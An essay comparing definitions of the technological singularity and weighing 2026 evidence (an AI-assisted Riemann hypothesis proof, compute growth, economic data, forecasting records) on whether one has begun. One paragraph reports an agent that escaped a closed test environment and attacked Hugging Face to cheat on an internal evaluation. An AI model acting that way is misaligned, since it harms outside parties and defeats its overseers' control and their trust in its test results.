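Eden also separates singularities caused by artificial minds from those caused by intelligence amplification, such as Kurzweil's merger. He describes the first kind as one of the greatest threats to human existence and the second as humanity's "most magnificent transcendence". This contrast is too simple, since Vinge worried that amplified humans would keep their inherited aggression.

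### Five imagined futures

The table below uses imagined cases to show how the definitions differ. Under Kurzweil's 2005 definition, a singularity occurs when technology changes so fast and affects people so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Under Vinge's, it is the creation of superhuman intelligence. Under the empowered-humans definition, it occurs when people gain so much power to act that the future becomes fundamentally unpredictable.

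| Imagined future | Kurzweil | Vinge | Empowered humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People merge smoothly with machines on the forecast date | Yes | Yes | No |
| A superhuman mind has known goals and acts predictably | No verdict | Yes | No |
| Cheap factories copy themselves, without any smarter minds | No verdict | No | Yes, if they spread too fast for forecasters |
| A new technology lets small groups destroy cities | No | No | Yes, unless the outcome is foreseeable |
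| Superhuman systems change society only slowly | Not yet | Yes | No |

Kurzweil predicts the smooth merger for 2045. Vinge would also call it a singularity, because the merged minds would be superhuman. In his 2005 talk, he cited Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff. But they might disagree about the date. Vinge's singularity would begin when the first merged mind clearly surpassed the best human minds, perhaps years before most people's lives had changed. On the empowered-humans definition, the merger wouldn't be a singularity if forecasters had correctly predicted both its date and what life would be like afterwards, because nobody would have lost any foresight. It might be one if they had got only the date right.

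LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* argues that only a superintelligence could always predict a superintelligence. This doesn't rule out the second future, because people need to foresee only the results, as in the chess example. The answer is yes by Vinge's definition, but no if he meant his point about understanding as a second condition.

Kurzweil's definition doesn't settle this case, because the description leaves out how much daily life changes. A superhuman mind that only proved theorems might hardly affect most people. By his 2024 definition, the case would not be a singularity unless people had merged with the machine. It is not a singularity under the empowered-humans definition, but this is less clear if the machine's known goal is to do whatever its owner asks. Forecasters then have to predict the owner, who has become an extremely empowered human.

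Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence, such as self-copying factories, would not lead to a singularity, because he expected progress to level off. Kurzweil's 2005 definition doesn't mention intelligence, so the factories would meet it if they changed life quickly, deeply and permanently. But they might only give everyone cheap goods and leave the rest of life much as it was. Kurzweil doesn't expect such factories to transform the world without smarter minds, so his forecasts don't help decide whether this case would count.

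A technology that lets small groups destroy cities is the clearest example of empowered humans, because the people who use it have ordinary minds. But if many reckless groups had the weapon and nobody had a defence, the future might be terrible but quite predictable. At the 1998 symposium, Brin listed self-destruction and a singularity as separate scenarios, and Vinge replied that self-destruction seemed quite plausible to him. In 2005 Vinge recommended Martin Rees's book *Our Final Hour* for its "plausible, terrible things that can happen without any singularity". Kurzweil's definition requires rapid technological change as well as a deep effect on people. A single weapon doesn't amount to rapid technological change, and would probably halt such change if it destroyed enough cities.

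If superhuman systems changed society only slowly, Kurzweil would say the singularity had not happened yet, and Vinge would say it had. In a message to the 1998 mailing list, Vinge allowed for a singularity that is "not recognizable". He had come to think it plausible that humanity and its technology could gradually become a single superhuman organism. An audience member at a 1982 AI conference had told him this had happened centuries ago. Such a gradual change would not be a singularity on the empowered-humans definition, because forecasters would have plenty of time to revise their expectations.

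Vinge's definition and the empowered-humans definition lead to opposite answers in all five futures because each future has either superhuman minds or unpredictability, but not both. Vinge expected the two to arrive together. Both definitions would apply if a company's superhuman AI gave its directors enormous power and nobody could foresee what they would do with it. Kurzweil's would apply too if that power quickly transformed human life.

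### Is the dispute only about a word?

Many disputes about the singularity would disappear if people agreed on what the word meant. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when an apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from a disagreement about what an expression means. His best-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People agree about where the man and the squirrel went, but disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

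Chalmers suggests testing for a verbal dispute by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. Suppose a superhuman machine arrives in 2030 and human life changes irreversibly in 2045. Vinge would date the singularity to 2030 and Kurzweil to 2045, but without the word they would agree about what happened in each year. Hanson and Vinge can also agree that farming sped up economic growth and left human minds much as they were, so whether farming was a singularity is a question about language.

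Other disagreements survive the test:

- Would progress level off if people had self-copying factories but no smarter minds?
- Could anyone usefully forecast what superhuman minds would do to the world?
- Would such minds transform the economy within weeks or over decades?

The people in this debate give different answers to all of these questions, none of which contains the word "singularity". The same claim can also lead to a verbal dispute with one person and a factual dispute with another. If Kurzweil says that the singularity will happen by 2045, a follower of Vinge may object only to his use of the word, while someone who thinks machines will never match human minds disagrees with him about what will happen.

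Using the word loosely can also lead to factual mistakes. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical article, gives Kurzweil's date of about 2045, then uses its own definition of the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. A reader could easily conclude that Kurzweil expects that point in 2045, although he expects machines to pass the human level around 2029.

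Chalmers notes that verbal questions sometimes matter in practice, for example when a law or contract depends on a word. If two people bet on whether there will be a singularity by 2045, and superhuman systems change society slowly, one could claim to have won by Vinge's definition while the other refused to pay by Kurzweil's, even though they agreed about what had happened.

### What to watch and what to prepare for

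People who adopt different definitions will look for different warning signs. A follower of Kurzweil would watch long-run trends in technology. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists Moore's law, internet speeds, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans among these trends. If they flattened, the follower would expect the singularity later. Since Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, preparing would largely mean making sure that people could do so in time.

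Vinge suggested several symptoms of a singularity in 1998. One was that engineers would stop designing very large systems with predictable, step-by-step methods and turn to less deterministic, biological ones. He thought people might then describe the most powerful systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Other symptoms were that the best research organizations would no longer have a shortage of scientists and engineers, and that technology would cause lasting unemployment instead of moving jobs to new industries.

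Vinge also described what failure would look like. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware added three units of effectiveness, a millionfold improvement would add only six. Large software projects would keep failing, however fast computers became. He didn't claim this was true, and he admitted he hadn't said how to measure effectiveness.

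Vinge's practical advice was to aim for a soft takeoff. He feared that a hard one might come at the end of an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win. In the last hours of the race, both might take enormous risks. He favoured intelligence amplification because it might help researchers keep up with events. He didn't think anyone could ban secret military work on it, so he wanted much more public research, with benefits for as many people as possible.

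Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggests looking for feedback loops with increasing returns, in which each gain makes the next one larger. He also recommends tracking progress towards AI and brain emulation because, in most growth models, growth becomes extremely rapid once people can copy skilled minds cheaply.

Someone worried about empowered humans would instead count how many people could use a dangerous tool, and compare how fast it could do harm with how fast others could respond. Preparing would mean licensing, monitoring and better defences. A government could therefore be ready for one kind of singularity and miss another. If small groups gained the power to destroy cities, laboratories might still be short of engineers and unemployment might be normal, so none of Vinge's symptoms would appear. A government that only tracked who owned dangerous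 tools might overlook a superhuman mind in a single laboratory.

### Why some writers dropped the word

Vinge conceded in 1998 that the greatest weakness of the name "singularity" was that it suggested something becoming infinite, which he had never meant. Another contributor to the symposium had proposed "the transcendence", which Vinge liked, though he noted that people sometimes associate transcendence with religion. Sandberg later wrote that the name "singularity" had led people to dismiss the idea as unphysical because they assumed it involved a mathematical singularity. He added that some critics wanted to avoid the term.

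Bostrom (2014) gave up the term "singularity" in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. This also meant he didn't have to defend Kurzweil's curves or Hanson's growth modes. He noted that economic growth had sped up before, but said that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rely on such patterns.

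Eden thinks those connotations have made it harder to get a hearing for serious concerns about AI, because critics have mocked the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds" and some attack the plots of films in which robots rise up against humanity. The organization that published Yudkowsky's essay also dropped the word, changing its name from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

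Thorstad kept the word "singularity" but gave it a narrow meaning. His "singularity hypothesis" is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. This claim can be checked with arithmetic. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such sustained growth very unlikely, partly because researchers usually find the easy ideas first. His opponents can dispute his figures and reasons, but it is hard to dispute a forecast of deep transformation that doesn't specify how much or how fast.

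The narrower terms do leave some imagined futures without a name. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of mind and "intelligence explosion" to a way of producing one. Neither describes factories that copy themselves or weapons that let a few people destroy a city. Like the arrival of a superhuman mind, those futures might bring a sudden loss of foresight. Bostrom's old suggestion, "the horizon", would be a better name for that loss than "singularity".

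## Has a singularity begun under any of these definitions?

Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who helped found it, say the singularity has begun. Other writers have said the same since a wave of mathematical results in November 2026. They use the word in different senses, so their claims need different evidence.

### What the claims mean

Altman first made the claim in June 2025, when he opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The essay nevertheless describes a gradual change, in which the singularity happens "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve" and wonders soon become routine. Altman expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, although ideas and energy will be wildly abundant.

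This is closest to what Vinge called a soft takeoff. Kurzweil's 2005 definition requires an irreversible transformation of human life, which Altman puts mostly in the future. The smooth curve can't show that the takeoff has started either, because an exponential has no knee. Altman borrows the phrase "event horizon", but he also makes dated forecasts. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, which it did, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

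The gentle version is hard to test. If daily life feels normal, that is what Altman told us to expect.

Altman repeated the claim in July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. A few days earlier, an agent powered by two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this and other advances. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, pointing out that the agent was pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut it down. In his view, a singularity would need an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself.

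Jackson's test is stricter than Vinge's in one respect, because a superhuman machine that did only what it was told would pass Vinge's but fail Jackson's. But the attack isn't good evidence for Vinge's kind of singularity either, because human hackers also break into companies.

Musk has repeatedly claimed that the singularity has begun. *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) mentions an instance from before January 10. He posted the claim twice on November 22, according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) shared in *Welcome to the Singularity*. In one post, he welcomed readers to the singularity because a new version of Tesla's self-driving software was supposedly 25 times safer, which wouldn't satisfy any definition discussed so far. In the other, he said that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", which is Vinge's criterion.

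EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports that Musk also has a test for superintelligence, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would meet. The article wrongly calls the hypothesis unresolved. A mathematician working with an AI model had already proved it, so AI has passed Musk's test if it gets the credit for the proof.

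Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, thinks that a singularity in the sense of Good's intelligence explosion may have begun within six days of that November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the slightly weaker claim that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes his forecast that the models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that we are not yet in a "post-human Singularity", because people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and must interpret the results.

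### Is the pace fast enough?

Computing capacity is growing very quickly, but its growth rate is not increasing. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

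Other measures of hardware seem to be growing faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled in one quarter of 2026. However, one supplier's best quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the record for one site can rise because companies are putting more of their chips in one place.

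Better algorithms also add to the growth by getting more out of each chip. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. If we simply multiply the two rates, the useful work that each year's new chips can do grows about 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. Almost no other industry grows this fast, but the growth is still exponential. For it to show the kind of acceleration Kurzweil expected in 2005, the growth rate itself would have to rise.

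If AI speeds up AI research enough, the growth rate of AI capability should start to rise. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind looked for such a speed-up in its own work and found no significant one. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and investment.

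A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. But only a sustained rise above the trend would be evidence of an explosion, and the October report doesn't show one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could accelerate its own development and bring an avalanche of advances by 2027, according to *Riemann Hypothesis* (The Korea Daily, 2026).

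The effects on the economy have been much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the data centre boom. He estimates that the construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market gains that came with it. The effect is small largely because most of the equipment is imported. At a normal growth rate of 2% a year, 0.6% is less than four months of growth.

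Furman's simulation covers extra spending but not any gain in productivity, which a transformation would eventually have to produce. He thinks there are signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise find small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. They add that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, before the autumn's results, but even a much better model takes time to change how firms work.

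The singularity has not begun by Kurzweil's 2005 definition. Some parts of technology may be changing fast enough to meet it, but human life as a whole has not been transformed. There is also no sign yet of the kind of new growth mode Hanson describes, in which the whole economy would double within weeks or months.

### Is there a superhuman mind?

The best evidence that Vinge's singularity has begun comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If true, it would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude over about six weeks.

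The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it within a day. Their statement, Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
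2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in the library.
4. Several separately written programs rechecked the logic.

Claude seems to have done much of the hardest work. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Together, Alpöge and Claude might count as superhuman, at least in number theory, by Vinge's third route, a close link between person and computer.

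The improvement was also strikingly fast. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, although it improved on a related result. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, published on August 12, covered the attempt. The proof appeared a little over three months later. Then, on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate computer-checked proofs of a 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic noted in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the mathematical claims.

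Yates (2026), a mathematician, writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that we may look back on the proof as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken people in arguably their hardest mental pursuit. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have given nobody any insight.

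They have a point about what mathematics is for. Reading Alpöge's proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. But a machine that finds a proof nobody else could find is better at finding proofs, whether or not people learn anything from it. The proof may also become easier to understand. VentureBeat reports that by November 27 Luke Sernau and others had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed, and that readable explanations were beginning to appear.

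The physics results are weaker evidence. A Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI used the model GPT-6 Astra to develop a quantum theory of gravity. Other physicists dispute the theory, and no program can check a theory of nature the way Lean checks a proof. The same model led the detailed work on a method for putting the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. Nathaniel Craig, the physicist who supplied the strategy, called this "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

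The systems still fall short on more ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test, published on November 17, in which researchers gave six models real tasks from their own organization. None of the models met the standard the researchers expect of an employee, though the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Wang similarly says that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence" but know-how in particular fields, "plumbing, and experimentation".

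Whether Wang is right depends partly on what we count as intelligence. Every day, people of average ability learn how an unfamiliar office works, notice which instructions matter and decide when a job is good enough, and these are intellectual tasks too. An AI that beats every mathematician but would fail its probation at a research institute doesn't clearly exceed the best human minds at most intellectual tasks. So Vinge's singularity has probably not begun. But Howlett's headline was out of date within three months, so this verdict could change quickly too.

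### Robots and empowered people

A lower-order singularity could start in factories instead. Altman imagines making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way" and says those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots.

Epoch AI's figures for robot production imply that factories now make about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. At that rate, making the first million would take about 60 years. It would take about 12 years if output kept doubling every three years, and two if factories made as many robots as the supply of gearboxes allows.

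Self-copying production also requires robots that can build and run a factory that makes more robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept for a much simpler task, and a robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs people nearby. On this evidence, self-copying production hasn't begun.

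Empowered humans are easier to find. A 16-year-old high school student contributed to November's run of solved problems by using her own AI pipeline on a laptop to settle conjectures in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Like the non-specialist who directed the attack on HAWK, she did work that until recently would have required an expert. But settling a conjecture makes hardly anything else harder to predict. Under the broader notion, her new power would matter only if many people had similar power over things like money, weapons or disease, and forecasts failed as a result.

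### How forecasts have fared

The best test of AI forecasts so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. The institute checked the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

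The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve by the summer of 2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
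| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in an earlier contest, which the statistician Jacob Steinhardt described in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). In August 2021 they expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

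These are bad misses, but they don't mean that AI had become unpredictable. A forecaster who consistently expects milestones too late can correct for this by predicting earlier dates. She couldn't do that if some milestones came ten years early and others ten years late, with no way to tell in advance which would be which. Outside AI, the tournament's participants also made mistakes in the other direction. They expected the price of hydrogen made with clean electricity to fall faster than it did.

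Kurzweil's errors have mostly been in the opposite direction. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he listed predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later reviewed 147 of the 2009 predictions and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asked volunteers to judge 172 statements about the same year, and they rated only about four in ten as true or weakly true. One wrong prediction was that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer.

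Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), with 105 statements. This time volunteers rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and about half as plainly false.

Kurzweil's score is higher than Armstrong's partly because Kurzweil gave himself credit for some things that were only about to happen. The drop in accuracy from his ten-year forecasts to his twenty-year ones is more informative. He made both sets in 1999, and Hanson's fog would lead us to expect the more distant forecasts to be less accurate. We can't tell from these lists whether ten-year forecasts have become harder to make since then. Kurzweil may yet do better with his forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

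Forecasts of a milestone's consequences can be wrong whether or not forecasts of its date are right. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, once said that if an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". When an AI did prove it, he compiled the proof himself and called it "a human triumph, and a day for celebration". His earlier prediction may still turn out to be right.

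### What a general fall in foresight would look like

A missed milestone is weaker evidence than a general fall in forecasting skill, because every forecaster misses some questions. One miss can have little effect on a forecaster's Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score for a forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

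Suppose someone answers 40 yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence and gets nine in ten right. Her average Brier score is 0.09, where 0 is perfect and 0.25 is the score for answering 50% every time. If we replace one typical answer with the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold, which scores 0.95, her average rises only to 0.11, and she can still predict most of what she could before. A singularity by the unpredictability definition would push her scores towards 0.25 on most of the questions, including those about population, trade and who governs.

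To detect that, researchers would need to ask the same questions every year, each at several distances, such as one, three and five years ahead. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they would also need to compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. If only the AI forecasts were poor, the problem would be limited to AI forecasting. If skill fell across all the questions, and at shorter distances each year, it would look like the approaching wall that Vinge described.

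Nobody has published a record like this for the past few years. The tournament's checks cover only one round of forecasts, and the economic evidence, though it may not count for much, points the other way. If AI has changed American output by less than 1%, ignoring AI would have caused little error in a 2022 forecast that extended the GDP trend.

We also can't check a five-year forecast made in 2026 until 2031, so our ability to predict the 2030s could already have collapsed without showing up in any record of accuracy. Forecasters' own uncertainty would show it sooner. If well-informed people who used to give a range of 2% to 4% for economic growth five years ahead began to give a range of −20% to 100%, and their ranges widened as much on most other questions, that would show they no longer thought they could predict that far ahead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, moved his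 long-standing date for human-level AI forward on November 25, 2026, but that is only one forecast, and a forecaster can move a date without becoming less sure of it.
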